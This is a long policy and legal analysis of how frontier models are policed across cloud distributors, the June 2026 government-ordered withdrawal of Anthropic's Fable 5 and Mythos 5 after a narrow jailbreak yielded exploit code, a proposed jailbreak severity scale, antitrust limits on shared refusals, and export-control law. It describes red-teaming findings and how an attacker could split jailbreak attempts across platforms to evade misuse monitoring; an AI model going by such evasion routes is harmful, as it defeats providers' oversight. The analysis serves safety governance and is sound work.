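The consultancy can see which employee login sent the requests, and it has their text if it keeps its own logs. It may also know that the utility hired it to test the software. Companies that handle the requests later can't tell this from the prompts.

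AWS knows the consultancy's account, payment details and IP address. It stores all 41 exchanges, its automated checks can connect them, and a reviewer can read the ones the classifier flagged. If AWS emails the consultancy, the consultancy may reply with a copy of its contract with the utility, and AWS then has to decide whether the contract is genuine.

Under AWS's current rules, Anthropic does not receive the prompts. AWS could describe the case to Anthropic or name the customer, but its public rules on abuse detection do not mention doing so. Anthropic can question customers directly. For example, the Anthropic terms that the reseller Carahsoft attaches to its sales require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use.

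The government may learn nothing about the engineer. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to notify officials when it identified significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, but it cannot report a pattern that only AWS has seen. For Bedrock, AWS describes reporting only child sexual abuse material to authorities. AWS could still report the engineer voluntarily, or officials could use legal powers to demand the records.

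If the engineer used Google Cloud with sharing turned on, Anthropic would receive the exchanges as they happened. On Foundry, Anthropic would have the exchanges from the start, but Microsoft would have the sign-in record. Investigating one customer is therefore easier on Bedrock or Google Cloud, where the distributor has both the prompts and the account details. When Anthropic searches for a campaign that spans several clouds, Bedrock is the hardest to include because AWS does not pass on the prompts.

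### Gaps between the platforms

An attacker can exploit this division by splitting the 500 variations equally among Anthropic's own service, Foundry, Google Cloud and Bedrock. The chance of success is still 92%, but each platform handles only 125 attempts. Anthropic can see the 250 sent through its own service and Foundry, and another 125 if Google shares them, but not the 125 on Bedrock. AWS and Anthropic could compare technical signs, such as a distinctive phrase or a shared payment card, without exchanging whole conversations. That would probably recover much of what Anthropic lost when AWS took over the review.

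A customer whom AWS suspends can then apply to Google for access to the same model. Google might ask about the customer and its use of the model, but nothing in the published terms requires AWS to warn Google or Anthropic about the suspension. If Anthropic had the names of suspended customers, it could close this gap for its own models by keeping one list of barred customers and requiring each cloud to enforce it.

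Legitimate customers also run into differences between the platforms. In August, a security firm in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some restrictions for defensive work, could not use that status on Google Cloud, but by November it could. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude and quotes a practitioner on Reddit who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry. Other Foundry users complained that they had to request capacity by form and hope for approval. A refusal on one cloud may therefore result from computing capacity or data location, so another cloud should not treat it as a sign of misuse.

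Resellers make enforcement harder because they stand between the seller and the user. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires resellers to impose equivalent duties on their customers in many cases and to let Google enforce them directly, but this does not tell Google who the users are. In November, Google made labels for individual end users generally available on its Gemini and Veo models (Releasebot, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). If a software company with 10,000 users gave each one a different label, Google could tell the company which label was attached to dangerous prompts, and the company could suspend that user without revealing a name. This is only a partial remedy, because a dishonest reseller could invent the labels.

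The platforms also differ in how fast they can change access. Anthropic can stop Fable on Foundry directly because it runs the servers, but on Bedrock and Google Cloud it relies on the distributor to act. The best public evidence comes from the return of Fable 5 in July, when nobody had a security reason to hurry. Anthropic restored its own service on 1 July. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) reports that a tester could not find the model through one of Bedrock's interfaces that day, in any region he tried, but that it was there on 5 July. Switching a model off is probably faster than restoring it, but if one cloud took even a few hours longer than the others, an attacker with accounts on all of them could keep using the model there.

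### When a shared refusal becomes unlawful

Closing these gaps requires companies to talk to each other, and many of them are competitors. American antitrust law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The legality of refusing a customer therefore depends heavily on whether the companies decided separately or together.

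| Conduct | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| AWS suspends a customer after its own review | Lawful choice by one company |
| Anthropic bars a customer from Claude and tells all three clouds | Usually lawful, because Anthropic is setting terms for its own product |
| Anthropic and OpenAI share technical signs of an attack, and each decides alone what to do | Usually lawful, but riskier if they also share prices or business plans |
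| Anthropic and OpenAI agree that neither will serve a customer | Serious risk of an unlawful boycott |
| A valid government order requires each company to refuse a customer | Lawful as far as the order reaches |

Courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effects in detail, especially when the companies involved control something the victim needs to compete and have no plausible justification. A start-up that builds its product on frontier models and loses access to both Claude and GPT in a boycott would have a strong complaint. The clouds face a similar risk if AWS, Google and Microsoft use Anthropic to assure one another that they will all cut a customer off from every AI model, because a court could find an agreement among them. If Anthropic instead tells each cloud separately to stop selling Claude to the customer, each is following its supplier's terms.

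Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than engineers might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the hazard. A 1941 case is an even closer parallel. Clothing makers had jointly boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, and the court did not let them justify the boycott by arguing that the copying was unlawful. AI developers who agreed to refuse any customer suspected of distillation would seem to be in a rather similar position.

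Sharing information carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A shared score leaves each company free to decide how to respond. The partners also want the framework to cover how developers should respond, which needs more care because an agreement to fix severe jailbreaks quickly should be easy to defend, but an agreement to cut off the same customers would not be.

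### What a government request changes

A valid order leaves companies no choice about whether to exclude the customers it covers. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic and the cloud distributors did not need to agree to stop serving those models to them. The order would not have protected an agreement between the companies to exclude the same people from other models.

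A request gives much less protection. OpenAI could lawfully accept the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 because it was deciding about its own product. But if officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on a list of customers, the companies could not have relied on the request alone as a defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their programme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity in a way Congress had not authorised.

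Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers one possible route. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence to antitrust claims for actions within the agreement. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not reasonably achieve the purpose. This process is slower than a phone call from the White House, but it creates a public record.

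Developers face a risk of private lawsuits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

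The subscribers' case concerns the pace of development, not a shared list of refused customers. Similar public statements are usually weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. A shared blocklist would give plaintiffs much better evidence, because the companies would have written down whom they refused and when each company joined.

For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which technical signs they may share, whether they may include a customer's name, and how to keep each decision separate. But it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and those who win can collect three times their losses. An exemption from Congress could stop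 such suits, but it would also make it easier for the largest developers to shut out a competitor and claim safety as the reason.

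## Withdrawing and restoring a model already on sale

The US government has once forced a developer to withdraw frontier models from sale. On 12 June 2026, after a letter from the Commerce Department, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, three days after releasing them. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The government and Anthropic agree on most of the sequence of events but disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was, and much of the evidence that could settle that question is still private.

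### From release to shutdown

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause" the release and failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes cooperation during the same weeks, with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helping the company attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Both accounts could be true, since the officials who tested the model may not have been the ones who wanted a delay.

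No tester found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguard could fully prevent narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only a specific behaviour.

Within days, Amazon's researchers found a narrow method that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. That same week, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior officials, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

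The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models on sale. Late that evening, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

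The jailbreak alone does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to get around and which Anthropic protects mainly by choosing who can use it. An official gave Axios a broader reason: the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Transformer concludes that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used a rule about foreigners to do it. The officials' failed attempt to delay the release supports this, but there is no public evidence for Transformer's assumption that they knew Anthropic would have to shut the models down completely.

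Other officials defended the order in more general terms. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". No official explained in these statements what Fable 5 had done that a weaker model could not.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from it.

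This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the method, because someone might have used the method on harder software and found flaws that Haiku 4.5 would miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but neither Amazon's report nor Anthropic's tests are public.

Anthropic also seems to have played down the exploit code. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it disclosed the code but still called the episode a borderline case involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work". A few days later, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. It placed finding flaws that other models can also find in a low-risk group, much of which Fable 5 allows, and writing exploits in a high-risk group that Fable 5 should block.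 By Anthropic's own categories, a safeguard had failed to block something it should have blocked, though the failure probably gave attackers very little help.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a failure of that size justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Some evidence supports this. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak quickly, but GPT-5.5 was on sale in June, and no similar order against it is known.

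The government's best reply is that Fable 5's safeguards held back more dangerous abilities than those of weaker models. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5, the same underlying model, finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards three days after its release, and they may not have known how much of its ability the method would expose. Shutting the model off for a weekend while experts found out would have been easy to defend. Eighteen days of controls are harder to justify if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, because testers could have repeated that comparison quickly.

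### Amazon's position

Amazon had a stake in Anthropic that Fortune valued at about $74 billion. Amazon also sold Claude through Bedrock, rented Anthropic much of its computing power, and trained its own competing models, the Nova family. It was a Glasswing partner too, and it had good reason to fear a strong hacking tool because a break-in at AWS could harm a great many companies.

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and it names Amazon among the partners who later reviewed the evidence with it. The report of Jassy's conversations with officials is less certain because it comes from a single Reuters source, and Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The source mentioned several technology leaders, but nobody has publicly identified the others.

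The public record does not establish who gave the report to the government or whether Amazon had shown it to Anthropic first. It is also unclear whether Jassy discussed this particular bypass, and whether he asked officials to do anything about it.

Hurting Anthropic would have been an expensive way for Amazon to compete. A 1% fall in the value of its stake would have cost Amazon about $740 million on paper, roughly twice the estimated commission Amazon and Google together took on Claude in 2025. Amazon would have kept some of the sales Anthropic lost, because Bedrock also offers OpenAI's models, but probably not enough to offset a serious fall in Anthropic's value. Rivalry could still have been a motive, since people in a large company can pursue different aims.

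AWS's behaviour is also hard to interpret. It apparently kept selling Fable 5 until Anthropic asked it to stop, although AWS could itself have suspended the model on Bedrock. Perhaps the people running Bedrock did not think the danger was urgent, or did not know about the report. Amazon may also have wanted the government to decide for all sellers at once, because stopping sales on Bedrock alone would have sent customers to Google and Microsoft. A sincere worry about security fits the known facts at least as well as a commercial plot.

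Distributors will probably find more jailbreaks, because they employ skilled security researchers and have early access to the models. Discouraging them from reporting what they find would be a mistake. A distributor with financial interests can still be right about a technical finding, but those interests are a good reason for someone neutral to reproduce it before the government acts. No public information shows whether anyone, including CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing office), did this before the letter went out.

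### The new classifier

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It has not published a figure for variations on the technique. The classifier may still work more widely, because some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

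The extra protection inconveniences honest users because the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block. It promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them.

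Anthropic says that CAISI, which tests models for Commerce, thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards. If that is right, Commerce restricted the model because of a failure in safeguards that its own testers thought well of. There is no public CAISI report to check this against.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, provides some independent evidence in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, but FAR.AI got past those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI published this four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so Fable 5's result probably reflects the new classifier and isn't evidence of how good the June safeguards were. Passing this test also doesn't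 guarantee that a model's safeguards will withstand other attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### How the models came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick during the talks, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Their sources said chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

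In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He mentioned no change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was worried about unknown users, because it had approved every organisation on the list.

Four days later, Lutnick announced that Commerce had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though the administration later denied approving releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

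Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own service and apps on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", without giving dates. A tester found it on Bedrock by 5 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Once the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, but said it was still coordinating with the government about restoring access for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. The government evidently kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 after withdrawing the order.

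### What Anthropic promised the government

On 30 June, Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to models, help with testing and notice of jailbreaks. It also agreed to let them test its safeguards before a broad release and its repairs afterwards, and to show them its threat reports before publication. Anthropic would join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and help officials and competitors write voluntary security and evaluation rules for all frontier developers.

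Anthropic said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded. They specify no deadlines or amounts of computing power, and neither side has said publicly that they were a condition for lifting the controls. The promise to let officials test safeguards as well as models is probably the most useful one for a future dispute. If government testers had already measured how often narrow jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, Amazon's report would have been less surprising.

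### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with the three cloud companies and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

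Assessors give a jailbreak points for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, then add them up. Capability gain counts only what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. If that gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon.

In a hypothetical mild finding, a hobbyist posts a prompt that gets a model to point out one well-known flaw in an old web program, and a free scanner also detects that flaw. In a hypothetical severe finding, somebody posts a prompt that gets a model to produce working attacks on many kinds of software, good enough to save experts a lot of time.

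| Criterion | Mild finding | Severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because a free tool does the same | Highest score |
| Breadth | Zero, because it works on one flaw | Highest score |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because it works on the first try | Highest score |
| Discoverability | Highest score, because it is public | Highest score, because it is public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

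Anthropic's own examples follow much the same pattern. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company gave a CJS-4 rating to a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a CJS-0 rating to an attack example from common tutorials.

If a trusted researcher had found the severe prompt and reported it privately, discoverability would have fallen to zero and the total would have dropped, perhaps by enough to lower the level. The lower score is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the prompt, but attackers may be trying similar prompts. Assessors should use their power to raise the level in such cases.

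Jailbreak scores also depend on the date. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before then would have been serious, but today the same output scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single flaw, but if abilities in general are scored this way, each strong model on sale makes jailbreaks of the others look milder, even if the total danger is growing.

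By Anthropic's account of June, Amazon's finding showed no capability gain, so it would rate CJS-0. Officials who thought the exploit code gave attackers something extra would have gone on to score it. The scale would not have ended the argument, but it would have narrowed it to whether weaker models can do the same thing, which testers can check. Who runs that test matters a great deal, and Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which the capability-gain rule favoured its side.

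Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and so have an incentive to score them low. They want public scoring rules, appeals to an independent expert and eventually an outside clearinghouse that receives reports, grades them and alerts every affected developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing, so he has both experience of the subject and a stake in it. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

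Anthropic handles reports of cyber jailbreaks better than most developers. Anyone can report one in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and its programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks remains closed and confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is more open because the June order put Anthropic under pressure.

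In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria, but it is unclear whether the forum developed its system from the CJS draft.

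### What a withdrawal needs

Most of what an orderly withdrawal requires was missing or incomplete in June.

| Element | Present in June? |
|---|---|
| Evidence shared with the developer | Partly: verbal at first, reviewed together later |
| A threshold for action | None published |
| A scope the developer can enforce | No |
| Notice to customers | No |
| A fallback model | Yes, for most uses |
| Conditions for restoration | Only in general terms |

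A developer needs to see a weakness before it can repair it, but on 12 June Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had probably led to Commerce's letter. Commerce could have attached the report or, if it was too sensitive, shown it to a few employees with security clearance.

A severity scale could set the threshold for withdrawing a model if the government specified which action follows from each level. For example, officials might withdraw a model only for a CJS-4 jailbreak that an independent tester has confirmed, and set a deadline for repairing a CJS-3. In Anthropic's draft, the company promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but the draft does not define the government's role.

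The government's order could have restricted what the model does instead of who uses it. Anthropic can make its classifiers block more requests, so officials could have asked the company to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Most customers would have kept Fable 5 for their other work. Stricter classifiers might not have stopped this jailbreak, because a jailbreak gets around safeguards. But testers could have checked within days, and officials could have ordered a full shutdown if the measure failed.

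The order may have slowed the repair, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If any of them worked on the safeguards, they could no longer use the model they were supposed to fix. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who follows export controls, complained to Reuters that the order stopped Canadians and Britons at the company from doing research and development.

Warning customers before a withdrawal also alerts attackers, who could hurry to use the jailbreak before the shutdown. Immediate withdrawal is better when the jailbreak is severe and public. But if it is narrow and only a few researchers know about it, a day or two of warning adds little risk and lets a hospital or bank move its software to another model.

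A substitute model has to be good enough for the customer's work. Opus 4.8 remained available and was already answering the requests that Fable 5 blocked, so it was a reasonable substitute for ordinary customers, but a poor one for security teams that needed Mythos 5. Those teams may have been able to go back to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models.

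Officials described two conditions for restoring the model. Anthropic had to fix the bypass, and the government had to harden its own systems. Anthropic could influence only the first, and nobody outside the government could tell when the second was met. A better order would name the test the repaired model has to pass and who will run it. It would also end the restriction on a set date unless officials renew it with reasons, and let the developer set a single hour for all cloud distributors to switch the model back on.

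## The legal powers to compel a restriction

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release, so the Commerce Department used export control law when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Congress wrote that law mainly for goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. A customer who sends prompts to Claude receives only answers. Lawyers disagree about whether that is an export, and no court has ruled on the question.

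### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to items, which can be software, technology, or physical products such as chips. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design of a jet engine or an engineer's explanation of how to build one.

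Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person is a release, and the law treats a release inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, it has exported the design to India under the law. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so the June order did not cover a French engineer with a green card.

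Most items need no licence for most destinations. BIS publishes a list of those that do, and it normally changes the list through a public rule. It can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it confidentially tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters often come before wider public restrictions. Anyone who wilfully ignores a licence requirement risks up to 20 years in prison, so a company has a strong reason to comply before disputing it.

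Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. In it, Commerce required a licence to send either model abroad, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies one legal ground for this in the 2018 Act and another in the regulations. It also describes two of Commerce's assumptions as new: that a model is itself a controlled item, and that giving someone access to it is an export.

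### An interim control on one company's model

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One example in the subsection is notifying a person that a licence is required. Commerce was therefore probably entitled to write to Anthropic alone.

An earlier condition in the same section is harder to meet. The control has to concern a technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which Congress required to include public comment. BIS named artificial intelligence as a candidate in 2018, but there is no public sign that it had completed the process for frontier models by June. A court might read "interim" as permission to act first and identify the technology afterwards, since an emergency can't wait for public comment, but that reading would let Commerce skip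 a step that Congress required.

The model also has to count as "technology". Mayer Brown points out that Commerce named no controlled item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. Software for breaking into networks is the obvious candidate, but Anthropic's tests suggested that much weaker models could write the same exploit code.

BIS could have acted more openly by using 0Y521, a temporary list category for items it has not yet classified. Mayer Brown suggests that a listing there could set technical thresholds for all developers. BIS used the category in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. A similar entry for frontier models would have covered any rival model above the threshold, whereas the letter left GPT-5.5 on sale.

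### The military-intelligence rule

Commerce's other ground was section 744.22 of the regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A tool that finds unknown software flaws is useful to such services, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for this concern.

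The difficulty is that the order covered a Canadian programmer and a British government tester on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this rule odd and notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Commerce could reply that the rule covers diversion, in which a forbidden user gets an item through a permitted one. Chinese developers had used resellers and false accounts to reach Claude, so restricting only customers who admitted to being in China would have stopped very few of them. This is a good argument for licensing resellers or unverified accounts abroad, but not for locking out a Canadian employee of an American company. It also hardly explains why Commerce included Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom Anthropic had already identified and hired.

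A narrower order would have been easier to defend in court, but it might have achieved little. Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China and companies under Chinese control. Such an order would have added a legal penalty for failing to keep them out, without making them easier to identify.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government's legal theory is at least plausible. His paper, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, treats control of a model's weights, its outputs and access to it as separate legal problems.

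The weights fit export control best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent them to a server in Singapore, it would be exporting them in the usual sense. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that in the long run this would make it very hard for American developers to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

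It is less certain whether export controls cover a model's outputs. If Claude gives a foreign customer working instructions for a controlled weapon, the answer itself may be "technology", and Anthropic has plainly released it. Rozenshtein considers this arguable for information that would help with cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce restricted the models by name and did not mention particular outputs. Most of the outputs the order stopped were also harmless, such as a contract that Fable 5 drafts for a law firm in Toronto, which is not information needed to build a cyberweapon.

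To justify stopping all use by foreigners, Commerce therefore has to rely on access, and there its own past advice counts against it. BIS published three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

- **2009:** A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter of data that its customer produces with it and sends abroad.
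- **2011:** Because the cloud company is not the exporter, it does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data on its network.
- **2014:** A company that lets customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not exporting the software.

The 2014 opinion is the closest to Claude's situation, since customers use the model without downloading it. The 2009 opinion helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, because the customer in that case created the data and the cloud company supplied only computing power, whereas Claude writes the answer itself. Commerce could accept both opinions and still argue that a dangerous answer from Claude is an export by Anthropic.

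All three opinions depend on their facts, and BIS wrote them before anyone sold access to a model that could write attack code. BIS can change its position, but the opinions are still on its website, and companies have built a large industry in reliance on them. A judge would probably want to know why access to Claude is different from access to other online software.

The rules on release support the same conclusion. When BIS revised them in 2016, it explained that a foreign person who only sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" does not count as a release. Someone who uses Claude sees neither the weights nor the source code.

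Commerce could also try to rely on another part of the regulations. A company can store encrypted technology on foreign servers without exporting it, but giving a foreign person the password or decryption key is an export. Commerce might compare that password to the key a customer uses to reach Claude. The comparison fails because the password lets the user read the technology, while a Claude key only lets the user ask questions.

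### Distillation and published software

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model may transfer much of the technology through distillation. If a customer can collect enough of the model's answers, it can train a copy even though the weights stay where they are. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, and Commerce could use that accusation against the company.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is almost unreadable. The rule on deemed exports covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to Claude a deemed export.

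The comparison is good but incomplete. The exclusion for object code applies to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation may also be a more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reverse engineering is to copy a program. Even so, the argument supports a control on mass extraction more strongly than a ban on use, because a foreign programmer who asks for help with 20 bugs gets 20 answers, which are almost no help in rebuilding the model. Commerce could have required a licence for very large volumes of use by foreign customers, or for accounts that showed signs of distillation.

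Anthropic might also have used the exception for published software in section 734.7, which excludes from the regulations software that a company has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible option for Anthropic, but it seems weak. Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 widely, but it kept the weights secret and forbade customers to distill the model. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. The exception is much more useful to developers of open-weight models.

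### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Claude, and its programmers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction blocking its enforcement in the meantime.

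Legion based its standing on its contract with Anthropic, which gave it a right to use Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 Act and the law on emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). This mattered because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A company therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it acted unreasonably.

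Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, so the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers, confirms that the case was dropped in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

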